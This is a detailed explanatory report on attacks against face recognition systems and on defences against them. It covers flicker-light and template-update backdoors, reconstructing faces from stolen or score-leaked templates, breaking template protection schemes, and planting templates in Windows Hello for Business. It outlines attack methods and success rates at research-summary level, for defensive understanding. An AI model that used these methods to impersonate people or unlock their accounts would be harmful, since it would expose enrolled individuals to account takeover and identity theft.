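The enrolled person doesn't have to be an accomplice. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice. A phone camera records an image row by row, so the flicker appears as coloured stripes across the face. If the victim enrols under such lamps, an attacker under similar light may match the striped template. This worked in up to 88% of cases in simulation and up to 40% in physical tests with three attempts. The attacker must control the lighting when the victim enrols, which is plausible in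 a shared office but not at a passport counter.

### Controls at enrolment and what they cost

The most effective control is for an official to take the photograph. The applicant then can't submit a morph, and the official can have any pattern removed. Ngan and Grother point out that some applicants would have to travel a long way. Certified photographers in town halls or post offices would shorten the trip, but the agency has to train and vet them and give them a secure line for sending the pictures. An unattended photo booth is another option, but someone could hold up a morph on a tablet unless the booth has a good liveness check. None of these measures affects passports already issued, which remain usable until they expire.

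Companies and universities often have no such desk. Chen and colleagues surveyed users of face recognition, who reported that they were rarely supervised at enrolment or afterwards. Many had enrolled by uploading a picture. The researchers recommend liveness checks at enrolment, software to detect patches, and a prompt to take off face masks at the door. With the prompt, users would lose the convenience that led manufacturers to add mask support. People who cover their faces for medical or religious reasons would need another way in, such as a card with a PIN.

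Retraining the network to resist such patterns is less promising. When Chen and colleagues tried it on one model, the patterned faces at first became less similar to one another, but as training continued the network got worse at recognising ordinary faces and the similarity rose again.

Automatic quality checks are cheaper. Busch presents OFIQ, a free program that measures whether a portrait is sharp and shows an uncovered face with a neutral expression and a closed mouth. It can tell applicants what to correct, though some photographs have to be retaken. A retouched morph can still meet all these requirements, because they concern how usable the picture is, not whose face it shows. Covered faces can also pass, as Le Roux and colleagues found when they added a different quality check to one of their systems. That check passed 79% of faces with a mask pattern and 90% of those with a small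 patch.

Passport agencies can also compare the new photograph with all earlier ones. When someone renews a passport with a genuine picture, the search should return that person's old photographs with very high scores. A morph gives lower scores, and the search may also return the second person. In a first application, the search may reveal that the other person in the morph already holds a passport. Many agencies already have the software for this.

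A duplicate search can't find a partner who isn't in the database, such as a foreign criminal. Ageing also lowers the scores of honest applicants, and their relatives may appear in the results. As the earlier calculation showed, even a strict threshold returns several strangers per search in a national database, and someone has to examine each one.

### Templates that update themselves

After enrolment, people age, grow beards, buy new glasses and hold their phones at angles the enrolment pictures didn't cover. Some systems therefore add newly accepted samples to the template so that the owner doesn't have to enrol again. Around 2018, Apple's Face ID could add a sample after a successful unlock, or after a failed one if the user promptly entered the passcode.

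*Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, studies how an attacker could use template updates to gain permanent access to someone else's device. The attacker has one photograph of the victim and can reach the device's camera. The attacker wears a series of glasses with coloured frames, each computed to move the attacker's embedding part of the way towards the victim's. The first pair has to bring the embedding just inside the accepted region. The system then adds this sample to the template, which extends the region towards the attacker, so the next pair can change the face less. Eventually the attacker gets in without glasses.

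A simplified one-dimensional example shows how quickly this can happen. The victim's ten enrolment samples are at 0, the attacker's bare face is at 10, and the system accepts anything within 6 of the average of the stored samples. The attacker first submits a sample at 6, which moves the average to 6/11, or 0.55, so the next sample can be at 6.55. After ten such samples the average is 4.01, and the system accepts the attacker's bare face. The victim is also still within 6 of the average and notices nothing. If the system instead compares a new face with the nearest stored sample, the attacker needs only one step, because 10 is within 6 of the first sample at 6.

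Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack for 1,000 attacker-victim pairs by adding the glasses to photographs. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The table gives the results for FaceNet when the attacker knew the network.

| How the system compares a new face | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
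|---|---|---|---|
| With the average sample | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| With the average, recent samples counting more | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| With the nearest sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |

Across all the networks and methods tested, more than 70% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts. The system rejected about the same share of the victim's own pictures as before. In earlier attacks of this kind, the system discarded old samples and soon locked the victim out, which would have prompted a new enrolment.

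When the attacker had to design the glasses on a different network, only about 15% of attacks succeeded, mostly because the system never accepted the first pair. Lovisotto and colleagues also used lenient thresholds, set where the two error rates were equal, at roughly 1% to 3%, whereas Busch gives an FMR of 0.01% as an example of a typical setting. A stricter threshold would make the first step much harder. No one wore real glasses in front of a camera, where small differences in light and angle could spoil a carefully calculated step.

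### Limiting the updates

Lovisotto and colleagues propose a defence based on the fact that the attacker's samples all lie in the same direction from the victim's average. For each new sample, the system compares its direction from the average with the previous sample's direction. If the two are too similar, it removes the samples. In the simulation, the defence caught more than 99% of attacks at the second sample, when the system still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's bare-face pictures.

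Honest changes in appearance can also point in one direction. When the detector was set to miss attack samples and flag legitimate ones at the same rate, the error rate for FaceNet was about 8% overall but 14% for people wearing glasses or sunglasses. A single false alarm does little harm, since the system only discards a sample. But someone with new glasses needs these updates and may have to enter the passcode more often without them. The test also used unbroken series of attack samples. On a phone that its owner unlocks many times a day, the owner's samples would come between the attacker's, and a comparison of consecutive samples might miss the pattern.

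A system can instead require more evidence before each update. Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, asked for a PIN or password first, at least around 2018. This stops an attacker who doesn't know the PIN or password, but it interrupts the user, and people use face recognition largely to avoid such interruptions. A system can also set a stricter threshold for updates than for unlocking. This adds no extra step, but it would exclude the pictures that differ most from the template, such as those showing a new beard, which are the most useful for updating it.

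## Secrecy of stored embeddings

A face template looks harmless because it is a list of numbers that nobody could recognise as a particular person. Privacy law has also encouraged operators to store templates instead of photographs. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) cites the EU's data protection regulation, which limits personal data to what is necessary, and Chinese rules in force since June 2025, which generally forbid organisations to store raw face images without the person's separate consent.

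A stored embedding, or template, contains the information that distinguishes one person from another, which is enough to draw a face. An impostor can use any image whose embedding is close enough to the template, not just the original photograph. Researchers call the reconstruction of such an image from a template "template inversion".

### How template inversion works

The attacker needs a stolen template and access to the network that computed it. Black-box access is enough, meaning that the attacker can submit pictures and read the resulting embeddings, for example with a software kit bought from the supplier. The attack then has three steps:

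1. The attacker runs many public face pictures through the network and records the embedding of each.
2. The attacker trains a second network, the generator, to turn each embedding back into its picture.
3. The attacker feeds the stolen template to the generator, which outputs a face.

The generator's training data includes no pictures of the victim. The generator learns how embeddings relate to faces in general, so it works for people it was not trained on, just as the embedding network does.

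*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of this attack on templates from neural networks. The attack used black-box access to FaceNet. At a threshold set for a false match rate of one in 1,000, FaceNet matched 95.20% of the reconstructed faces with the photograph the template was made from, and 58.05% with a different photograph of the same person.

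Both figures matter because an attacker who returns to the system that leaked the template only has to match that template, while one who tries another service will usually have to match a different photograph of the victim. The attack also threatens anonymity. When Mai and colleagues searched a collection of portraits with faces reconstructed from other photographs of the same people, the right person came first in 92.84% of searches.

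### Better pictures and other networks

The generator in that study learned to draw faces from scratch, and its pictures were blurry. Most later methods use StyleGAN, a ready-made generator that produces realistic faces from an internal code, and only learn to translate templates into this code. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, in *Template Inversion Attack using Synthetic Face Images against Real Face Recognition Systems*, trained the translation on 25,000 faces generated by StyleGAN, so their attacker needs no real photographs. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-FTI*, added a step that predicts details such as eye shape and lip fullness from the template. LBFTI uses separate generators for the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin instead of StyleGAN, and another generator to join the parts into a face.

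Shen and colleagues compared the three methods on ArcFace templates of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild. They also checked whether the pictures fooled ElasticFace, a network which the attack had not used. The table shows how many pictures passed at an FMR of one in 1,000.

| Method | ArcFace, same photo | ArcFace, other photo | ElasticFace, same photo | ElasticFace, other photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
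| Synthetic training faces (2024) | 98.8% | 66.0% | 89.5% | 62.8% |
| CLIP-FTI (2025) | 99.2% | 62.8% | 84.0% | 39.0% |
| LBFTI (2026) | 99.9% | 95.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

Nearly every picture gets past the network it was made for. Most of the progress in 2026 is in the last column, the hardest case and the one that matters to a thief who tries the face on another company's system. The pictures also look more like their victims, which could help a thief get past a human guard. In a survey, 85% of participants found LBFTI's pictures the most similar to the originals.

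Age differences still make the attacks less successful. On AgeDB, where photographs of one person can be decades apart, only 33% of LBFTI's pictures matched another photograph of the same person on ArcFace, and 25% on ElasticFace. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel noticed that some of their failures involved elderly people or people with dark skin, whom StyleGAN's training pictures under-represent.

Shen and colleagues describe the attacker's access in the table as black-box, but they correct their generator during training by comparing embeddings that ArcFace computes, which ordinarily requires ArcFace's parameters. Anyone can download those. For a supplier's secret network, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's black-box tests are a better guide. They used ArcFace only as a stand-in during training and got into systems based on five other networks in 36% to 82% of attempts at the same FMR, compared with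 85% for ArcFace itself.

A stricter threshold does little against someone who has the whole template. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik et al., 2026) describes an inversion network for a public version of ArcFace. The images it reconstructed had an average similarity of about 0.98 to the embeddings they came from, well above the 0.54 threshold for an FMR of one in a million on that version of ArcFace.

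### When the thief doesn't know the network

All these attacks assume that the thief knows which network produced the template. Different networks assign unrelated lists of numbers to the same face, so a generator trained for one can't reconstruct faces from another's templates. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) fed AdaFace templates to four inversion methods trained on ArcFace. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, about one reconstructed picture in 1,000 matched its victim, no better than chance.

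They then trained a single generator on templates from five networks that spread embeddings in different ways. On six types of template it had not been trained on, 25% to 37% of its pictures matched the original photograph, and about 15% to 17% matched a different photograph of the same person. Keeping the choice of network secret therefore offers some protection, but an operator can't rely on it. A thief who got into the database may well find the network on the same server and, if not, could try the popular public networks one by one.

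### Reconstructing a template from its scores

An attacker can also learn a template without stealing it if the system reveals its similarity scores. Each score is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the template and the submitted face's embedding, so an attacker who knows that embedding gets a linear equation for the numbers in the template.

Suppose that Anna's secret template is (2, 1, 2) again and the attacker has three faces with embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The system returns the scores 0.67, 0.33 and 0.67, which are Anna's three numbers divided by the vector length of her template, 3. The attacker now knows the template's direction, which is all that cosine similarity depends on.

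Recovering a whole template of 512 numbers would take 512 such faces. Kim and colleagues used only 100, which reveal only the part of the template that lies along 100 directions. If templates were spread evenly over all directions, the average similarity between this part and the whole template would be about √(100/512), or 0.44, which is too low for a strict threshold. But templates vary more along some directions than others, so Kim and colleagues chose the 100 directions along which a large public collection varies most. This raised the average to 0.64. In a test with no other source of error, more than 97% of these partial templates exceeded the threshold for an FMR of one in a million.

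The attacker doesn't know the target network's embeddings of the 100 faces either. But well-trained networks place faces in roughly the same positions relative to one another, so the attacker can solve the equations with embeddings from a public network. To correct for the remaining differences, the attacker has the target system compare the 100 faces with each other. This takes 4,950 comparisons, but the attacker can reuse the results for every victim. An inversion network then turns the solution into a picture.

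With 100 scores per victim, the pictures passed Amazon's Rekognition service in 92.8% of cases at a confidence threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. The method that Kim and colleagues built on succeeded in 0.33%. On three open models at an FMR of one in a million, the new attack succeeded in 32.63% to 89.27% of cases. The lowest rate was on the model that differed from the attacker's own in architecture, training data and loss. Earlier score-based attacks needed between 4,000 and 300,000 scores.

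Kim and colleagues had only black-box access to these targets, so the network they fooled was always different from the one they used to generate the pictures. They submitted each picture digitally and compared it with the enrolled photograph itself. Many of the pictures look little like the victim, even when they score higher than a second genuine photograph of that person. A guard who compared the two faces might therefore stop the attacker.

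The obvious defence is to return only "accept" or "reject". This stops outsiders, but not an employee of the service or a developer who can see the raw responses. Limiting queries also helps. At a threshold of 99, the attack rarely worked with fewer than about 50 scores. An operator that blocks an account after five failures should therefore be safe from it, provided the limit covers every way to compare a face with that template.

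Changing the network is another option. Kim and colleagues attacked a network trained to spread its embeddings more evenly and succeeded 41.33% of the time at an FMR of one in a million. Against a network designed for tighter thresholds, whose geometry differs more from that of public models, they succeeded 0.13% of the time. However, they used the same public network as a stand-in for the target in both tests, and an attacker might find one that resembles the target more closely.

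### Why passwords are easier to protect

Hashing long ago solved much of the problem of leaked passwords for websites. A well-designed website stores only a hash of each password, from which nobody can easily compute the password. At login, it hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash.

Hashing fails for faces because no two photographs give exactly the same embedding. Even similar embeddings have completely different hashes, so a system that compared hashes would reject Anna every time.

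The operator could instead encrypt the template and decrypt it for each comparison, but the system then needs the key at every login. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) points out that encryption achieves nothing if the key is stored with the templates and leaks with them. Encryption helps if the key is kept elsewhere, for example in a protected chip such as the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones. Even then, Mai and colleagues warn, an attacker may be able to trigger a login and copy the template while it is decrypted. In 2017 they knew of almost no supplier that protected its templates without special hardware.

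### What a protected template should achieve

The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 has four main requirements for protecting biometric templates:

- **Irreversibility:** nobody can feasibly recover the original template from the protected one.
- **Unlinkability:** nobody can tell whether protected templates in two databases belong to the same person.
- **Renewability:** the operator can cancel a leaked template and create a different one from the same face.
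- **Preserved accuracy:** the system still recognises people about as well as before.

Cancelable biometric methods scramble each template with a secret key and compare the scrambled versions. BioHashing, for example, combines the template with random numbers derived from the key and keeps only whether each result is above or below a threshold. After a leak, the operator can issue a new key. Homomorphic encryption instead lets a computer compare templates while they remain encrypted.

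In *Breaking Template Protection*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) tested what happens when the key leaks together with the protected template. They trained an inversion network for each protection method and submitted the pictures it produced to an unprotected system with the same embedding network, at an FMR of one in 1,000. They had white-box access to ArcFace and black-box access to ElasticFace.

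| Protection, with leaked key | ArcFace, Labeled Faces in the Wild | ElasticFace, Labeled Faces in the Wild | ArcFace, AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | 95.92% | 93.91% | 82.35% |
| BioHashing | 92.69% | 92.79% | 62.47% |
| MLP-Hash | 77.51% | 77.10% | 36.37% |

At the same threshold, ArcFace accepts 96.40% of genuine pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, so it accepts a picture made from a decrypted template almost as often as a real photo of the person. Scrambling destroys some information even when the thief knows the key, and MLP-Hash destroys the most, but none of the three methods is irreversible once the key is known. Systems with homomorphic encryption often use a single key for everybody, so stealing it can expose the whole database.

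### Fuzzy extractors

Fuzzy extractors are meant to work without a secret key. They turn different readings of the same face into the same secret, and the system stores only a hash of that secret. In a simplified example of the usual design, each reading is a single number, and Anna's reading at enrolment is 37.

1. The system finds the nearest multiple of ten, which is 40.
2. It stores the difference, +3, as a helper value that need not be secret.
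3. It stores a hash of 37 and deletes the number itself.
4. When Anna returns with a reading of 39, the system adds 3, rounds the result of 42 to 40, and subtracts 3 to get 37 again.
5. The hash of 37 matches the stored one, so the system accepts her.

If Berta comes with a reading of 58, the same steps give 61, 60 and finally 57, and the hash doesn't match. For real embeddings, the scheme replaces the multiples of ten with a lattice, which is a regular grid of points, here in 8 or 24 dimensions. The system splits the embedding into blocks of that size and rounds each block to a lattice point.

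The weakness is the helper value. A difference of +3 reveals that Anna's reading ends in 7. A thief learns little about a single number from its remainder, but the helper for a face contains such a remainder for every part of the embedding. Real faces occupy only a small part of the possible space, so a thief can learn a lot about the face from all the remainders together.

Prabhakar and colleagues exploited this in an attack called PIPE. They computed helper values for public face pictures and trained a generator to draw the faces from those values. The attacker has black-box access to the protected system and does not need to reverse the hash. With FaceNet embeddings, PIPE succeeded against more than 99% of the templates protected with the 8-dimensional lattice and 61.6% to 65.1% of those protected with the 24-dimensional one, depending on the picture collection. The threshold was loose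 and also accepted 0.6% to 1.5% of strangers.

Choosing a random grid point at enrolment doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the system picks 80 for Anna and stores 80 − 37, or 43. The thief subtracts the nearest multiple of ten and gets 3 again. An earlier inversion attack succeeded only 0.8% of the time against this randomised version in one test, but PIPE succeeded 61.4% to 66.5% of the time.

Another scheme draws a new random lattice for each enrolment, but it fails when the operator renews a template from the same photograph. In the version that Prabhakar and colleagues tested, each leaked record gives 120 linear equations for the 180 numbers of a shortened embedding. One record is therefore too little to determine the embedding, but two records made from the same photograph are enough. The researchers recovered the exact numbers for all 1,000 test images. If an operator responded to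 a leak by protecting the same photographs again, a second leak would expose the embeddings.

### A replacement and the limits of its proof

Prabhakar and colleagues propose Snapper-FE, which rounds Anna's 37 to 40 and stores a hash of 40, but no difference. A later reading of 39 also rounds to 40 and matches. A reading of 34 rounds to 30 and fails, although 34 and 40 are equally close to 37. To make up for such errors, the system cuts the embedding into 21 blocks of 24 numbers, hashes each block, and accepts a face if at least four hashes match.

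Against Snapper-FE, PIPE's pictures did no better than randomly chosen faces. But the protection made the system less accurate. On a collection of celebrity pictures, it accepted 83.5% of genuine attempts and 4.0% of strangers, compared with 91.1% and 0.6% without protection. Taking a majority vote over several photographs at login improved the protected system's figures to more than 92% and less than 2%.

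Accepting one stranger in 50 is still far too lenient for a bank or a border. It also makes impersonation easy after a leak, because the thief can search public photographs for one that matches the stolen record, as with an unprotected template. If one stranger in 25 passes, the search takes about 25 photographs on average. The system then accepts the matching photograph as the victim, though the search doesn't reveal the victim's face. Prabhakar and colleagues leave such impersonation to future work.

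They also prove that the stored hashes look random to an attacker, who therefore can't use them to find an embedding close to Anna's. The proof assumes that each block is hard to guess, even for someone who knows the blocks before it. For 32-bit hashes, which their implementation uses, the theorem requires that the best guess for a block have less than about a one-in-a-billion chance of being right.

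Prabhakar and colleagues haven't measured how predictable the blocks of real faces are, but their error rate suggests that the assumption fails. If 4% of pairs of strangers match in at least four blocks, two strangers match in at least 0.16 blocks on average. There are 21 blocks, so in at least one of them two strangers must match at least about once in 131 comparisons. A thief who guesses the most common value for that block will be right at least that often. The evidence for resistance to PIPE is therefore experimental, and the proof doesn't yet support it for real faces. A network with less predictable blocks might change that.

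### Comparing templates without decrypting them

Homomorphic encryption avoids the loss of accuracy. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers to get an encrypted result, which only the holder of the key can read. A similarity score consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, so the server can compute it without decrypting either face's embedding.

Encryption can satisfy the premise that stored templates stay secret if someone other than the server holds the key. The design must also keep the score secret. If the key holder decrypts the score and passes it on, an attacker can collect 100 scores and use Kim and colleagues' method, however well the encryption protects the stored template. Some systems avoid this by decrypting only the decision to accept or reject.

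The usual objection is computing time. *FaceLinkGen* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 system that took 2.83 milliseconds to compare two faces, a delay nobody would notice when unlocking an account. But at that speed, searching a database of 12 million templates on one processor would take more than nine hours.

### Disguised faces without a key

Other designs try to avoid the overhead of encryption by disguising the face on the user's device. The server receives only the disguised version, which it can match but a person can't recognise. PartialFace, MinusFace and DecoyFace all do this without a secret key. PartialFace and MinusFace remove most of the visible structure and shuffle the rest. DecoyFace mixes in another person's appearance, so that anyone who tries to restore the picture gets the wrong face.

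Guo and colleagues tested these systems against the service provider, from whom they are supposed to protect users. The provider can run the disguising program on public photographs but doesn't need to know how it works. In the FaceLinkGen attack, the provider trains a copy of an ordinary face recognition network to compute the same embedding from a disguised picture as the original network computes from the undisguised one. An existing generator then generates a face image from this embedding.

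The researchers trained on 30,000 people and tested on 2,000 others. To judge whether a reconstructed face showed the right person, they used two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon, which are independent of the networks in the attack. They used the Face++ threshold that corresponds to an FMR of one in 100,000 and Amazon's strictest setting.

| System | Face++, same photo | Amazon, same photo | Amazon, other photo |
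|---|---|---|---|
| MinusFace | 98.0% | 99.4% | 78.4% |
| PartialFace | 99.4% | 99.6% | 89.0% |
| DecoyFace | 81.0% | 74.9% | 41.9% |

Faces drawn from undisguised photographs reached only 92.6% in the last column, so that is roughly the highest score to expect there. PartialFace came close to it, which means its disguise hid almost nothing. DecoyFace hid more, although Guo and colleagues had to rebuild it from its published description because its code wasn't public.

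The MinusFace and PartialFace papers reported that a network built to restore the original picture failed against their methods. Guo and colleagues traced this failure to poor training of the attacking network. With a different training method and one added processing step, the same kind of network restored faces that Face++ accepted in 99.8% of cases for MinusFace and 100% for PartialFace. Only DecoyFace withstood this attack, with an acceptance rate of 1.4%, but it did not withstand FaceLinkGen.

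A small addition to the attacking network also predicted gender and age from the disguised pictures, almost as well as from undisguised photographs. It predicted gender correctly in 89% to 93% of cases and age to within about five or six years on average.

Guo and colleagues conclude that a keyless system can't easily separate what a computer needs for matching from what makes a face recognisable. If the server can match the data, a provider can train a network to extract the person's identity from it. The researchers recommend either encryption or a disguise that depends on a secret key. An attacker can't produce the training examples without the key, but the user then has to keep a key too.

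### What a leak means for the person

A person can't replace their face the way they can a leaked password, and NIST's tests with old mugshots show that faces change slowly. A template stolen today may therefore still be useful to a thief in the late 2030s.

The operator can replace its network and enrol everybody again, which makes the stolen embeddings useless for direct comparison. But by then the thief may have turned them into pictures of faces, and the results for LBFTI show that such pictures can also fool a network the thief has never used. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel showed their pictures to phone cameras on a tablet screen and had about the same success as with digital files.

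Leaked embeddings give a thief little new information about a politician's face, since good press photographs are already public. The leak matters more to somebody who has kept all pictures private, perhaps to hide from a violent former partner. It also exposes everyone in the database at once and links each face to a name or an account, so the thief doesn't have to find out who has an account where. Some breaches let intruders alter the records as well as copy them.

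Renewable templates help only if the operator introduced them before the leak. A person whose unprotected template has leaked can ask the operator to delete it, but the thief will still have a copy. The most useful remaining step is to add a PIN or a card to every account that a face alone can open. If a service offers neither, the person has to rely on its other checks to detect a fake face in front of the camera.

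## Integrity of stored embeddings and insider tampering

Someone who can write to the reference database can store Berta's template under Anna's name, so that the system accepts Berta's undisguised face as Anna's. A thief who only copies Anna's template still has to get a fake face past a camera.

The template premise therefore covers integrity and binding as well as secrecy. Integrity means that nobody can change a template undetected. Binding means that each template is stored under the account of the person it came from.

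### A public database and a secret one

Suppose a company with face recognition doors publishes its whole database on its website, but its enrolment office signs every record. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Each signature covers the name and the template together, and the doors reject any record whose signature is wrong. Anyone can read that Anna's template is (2, 1, 2) and reconstruct a face from it. But nobody outside the enrolment office can replace it with Berta's template, (2, −2, 1), because the signature would no longer match.

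Suppose a company encrypts all its face templates with one key that no employee can obtain, but signs nothing. A clerk with write access can't tell what the encrypted blocks contain, but can still copy the block from Berta's row into Anna's. The door system decrypts it as usual and lets Berta in as Anna. Nobody has read a template, and the copied block is exactly what the enrolment office wrote, except that it is now in the wrong row.

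Signing the template without the name would not stop the clerk, because Berta's template keeps its valid signature in any row.

| Database | Can a clerk read Anna's template? | Can a clerk change its numbers? | Can a clerk put Berta's template in Anna's row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, name and template signed together | yes | no | no |
| Public, only the template signed | yes | no | yes |
| Encrypted with one key, unsigned | no | yes, but blindly | yes |

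Electronic passports work much like the open company. The gate reads a portrait from the chip, and the issuing country's signature covers both the portrait and the holder's details. A forger can't replace the portrait, but if the passport office accepted a morph, the signature protects it just as well.

### How a face unlocks a Windows network account

The most thoroughly documented attack on stored face records concerns Windows Hello for Business, Microsoft's system for signing in to company networks without a password. Farke, Lassak and colleagues (2022) write in *Exploring User Authentication with Windows Hello in a Small Business Environment* that the system addresses common password problems such as leaks and phishing. In *Windows Hello for Business*, David and Oßwald (2025) of the German security company ERNW examined how the system stores and uses faces. Germany's Federal Office for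 Information Security (BSI) funded their research.

Their description of the sign-in, which they set out in full on their company's blog in Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business*, comes down to five steps:

1. When Anna enrols, her computer creates a pair of keys. It registers the public key with the company's identity provider, the server that manages all network accounts. The private key stays on the computer, protected by a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) if there is one. A TPM is a security chip that can use a key without revealing it.
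2. When Anna looks into the camera, Windows runs a liveness check and compares her face with the templates in a database on the computer.
3. If a template matches, Windows reads the account identifier stored beside it and issues a ticket for that account.
4. With the ticket, Windows decrypts the data that unlocks the account's private key.
5. The TPM signs a login request with this key. The identity provider checks the signature and admits Anna to the network.

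Windows uses the face only to find a matching record, and the account identifier in that record determines whose key Windows unlocks. Windows doesn't derive the key from the face. The identity provider receives a valid signature but no information about the face in front of the camera.

### Why an administrator can rewrite the records

The template database is a file with one record for each enrolled user. Each record contains the account identifier and the encrypted template. The file starts with an encrypted header that holds the key to the templates and a hash of the rest of the file. If somebody changes a record, the hash no longer matches.

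The protection depends on who can decrypt the header. Windows must decrypt it before Anna types anything, so the key can't depend on anything she types. Windows derives the key for an ordinary user's data from that user's password, but the biometric service runs under the computer's own system account, and everything needed to derive that account's key is on the computer. An administrator can therefore decrypt the header, read the templates, change the records and store a new hash that matches the changes, as David and Oßwald explain in another post on Insinuator.

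They describe the underlying problem as missing entropy, meaning that no secret enters the system from outside. A PIN would provide one, because Anna supplies a number that the computer doesn't already hold.

### Swapping two identifiers, then planting a template

For their first demonstration, David and Oßwald enrolled two people on one computer, one with an account on the company network and the other a local administrator. The researchers swapped the two account identifiers in the database and updated the hash. Each person's face then opened the other's account. The attack changed neither template, so only the binding between template and account had failed.

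A swap like this could attract attention, since the victim would look into the camera and be logged in to somebody else's account. It also requires the attacker to be enrolled on the same computer, a requirement that the later version, Faceplant, removes. As the researchers describe on Insinuator, the attacker enrols on any Windows machine, extracts the template and writes it into the victim's record on the target computer. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they demonstrated this at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. One researcher enrolled on a separate laptop, and his colleague's machine accepted his face moments after he had planted the template.

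If the planted template replaces the victim's own, the system stops recognizing the victim. Most people would blame the lighting and enter their PIN instead. An attacker could also restore the original template afterwards.

Neither attack gives access to every account in the company. A user's private key is stored on the computer where that user enrolled, so an attacker who plants a template under Anna's name on another computer has no key to unlock. The damage depends on who has enrolled on the compromised computer. David and Oßwald's worst case is a computer where an administrator of the entire network has enrolled, because an attacker who controls that computer can then take control of the network.

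### Microsoft's position and its hardware limits

Microsoft acknowledged the findings but pointed out that an attacker must already have administrative access to the computer. It also referred to Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS), an optional mode of Windows Hello that blocks the attack. David and Oßwald had expected this answer, since Microsoft had left similar problems unfixed and could already offer ESS as a remedy.

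With ESS, a layer of software beneath Windows divides the computer into an ordinary zone, where administrators work, and an isolated zone, which they can't read or change. The biometric software that receives the camera image and compares it with the templates runs in the isolated zone. This addresses the cause, because an administrator no longer has access to everything needed to open the database.

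ESS needs suitable hardware, including a camera that can send its images directly to the isolated zone. David and Oßwald found that new ThinkPads with AMD processors didn't support it, and Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* attributes such gaps to a missing secure camera sensor. Many company computers that could run ESS don't have it switched on. Microsoft has since widened support, but the extension Huculak (2026) describes in *Not sure whether to use Windows Hello or Enhanced Sign‑in Security* applies to external fingerprint readers and doesn't help face recognition.

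TechSpot and Biometric Update mention the TPM as a possible fix, but David and Oßwald had already explained why storing templates there would add little. The chip has limited memory, and Windows would have to read the templates from it without supplying a secret, so an administrator could do the same. Encrypting the templates with a key held in the chip solves the memory problem, but Windows must still be able to have the chip decrypt them, and an administrator could do that too. Outside ESS, the only real solution they see is to derive the key from the face, which would mean rebuilding the system around methods like the fuzzy extractors described earlier.

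The BSI published its complete 170-page analysis in July 2026, according to Insinuator's *windows hello for business full report has been released* (2026). SC Media's *German government report details Windows Hello for Business biometric security limitations* (2026) notes that the BSI examined Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021. Belfiore's *Le gouvernement allemand a fait du reverse engineering sur Windows Hello* (2026) reports the BSI's conclusion that a long PIN can be safer than a face or fingerprint without ESS. Fame Systems' *Windows Hello Under the Microscope* (2026) explains that entering the PIN supplies new information and that the TPM limits how often anyone can guess it. This comparison applies to an attacker with administrator rights, who could still install software that records the PIN as Anna types it.

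The BSI also recommends enrolling only one person per device. This rules out the swap and limits whose identity an attacker can take, but it doesn't prevent Faceplant, which needs only one enrolled victim.

### Can't an administrator do anything anyway?

Microsoft's reply reflects a common view among security engineers. Someone who controls a computer can already read its files, watch its screen and alter its programs, so listing one more thing they can do seems pointless.

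The objection is partly valid here. In 2024, Dirk-jan Mollema and Ceri Coburn showed that an administrator could decrypt the data protecting the sign-in keys and then authenticate as any user enrolled on the machine. Planting a face is a second way to reach the same accounts, and it matters mostly because fixing the first would not block it.

But controlling a computer does not give someone control of the network. Suppose a technician has administrator rights on a thousand office laptops, including one used by Anna in payroll, but no access to the payroll server. The technician plants a template on Anna's laptop, signs in as her and approves a payment, which the technician's own rights would not allow. Hijacking Anna's session after she signs in might also work, but a planted template lets the technician choose when to sign in, even while Anna is away.

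The technician also leaves a misleading record, because the payroll server correctly logs that Anna's key was used. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Expand passwordless access with confidence* announced new event logs that record whether somebody unlocked a device with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. These should help investigators in most cases, but here the log would record a face, and Anna would have to persuade her employer that it wasn't hers. If the technician had instead persuaded the help desk to reset Anna's password, the server would have recorded the reset, and she would have found that her old password no longer worked.

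Microsoft announced in the same post that after a restart, users will have to enter their PIN before they can unlock the computer with their face. An attacker who has planted a template would then have to reach the computer after Anna has signed in and before the next restart. This is a modest obstacle, since many people leave their computers running for days.

Malicious software often obtains administrator rights through some other flaw, so an attacker need not be an administrator. STAR Labs' *Windows Hello* (2026) lists a flaw in Windows Hello itself, now fixed, that let an attacker with no privileges tamper locally. The one-sentence description doesn't mention templates, so the flaw may not have involved the face database.

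### Doors whose records outsiders could edit

In two other cases, an outsider could get the power to edit records without first becoming an administrator. BioStar 2 is a web-based system from the Korean company Suprema that uses fingerprints and faces to control access to doors. In August 2019, Noam Rotem and Ran Locar of the review site vpnMentor reported finding a BioStar 2 database open on the internet. It held 27.8 million records, including the fingerprints of more than a million people, face images, logs of who had entered which building, and unencrypted passwords, some of them for administrator accounts. Suprema said far fewer people were affected.

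Rotem and Locar reported that they could also change data and add users, though most news coverage dealt with the loss of secrecy. An intruder could have replaced the fingerprint in an employee's account and walked through every door that employee could open, or created an account for a new employee. The database stayed open for eight days after Rotem and Locar found it.

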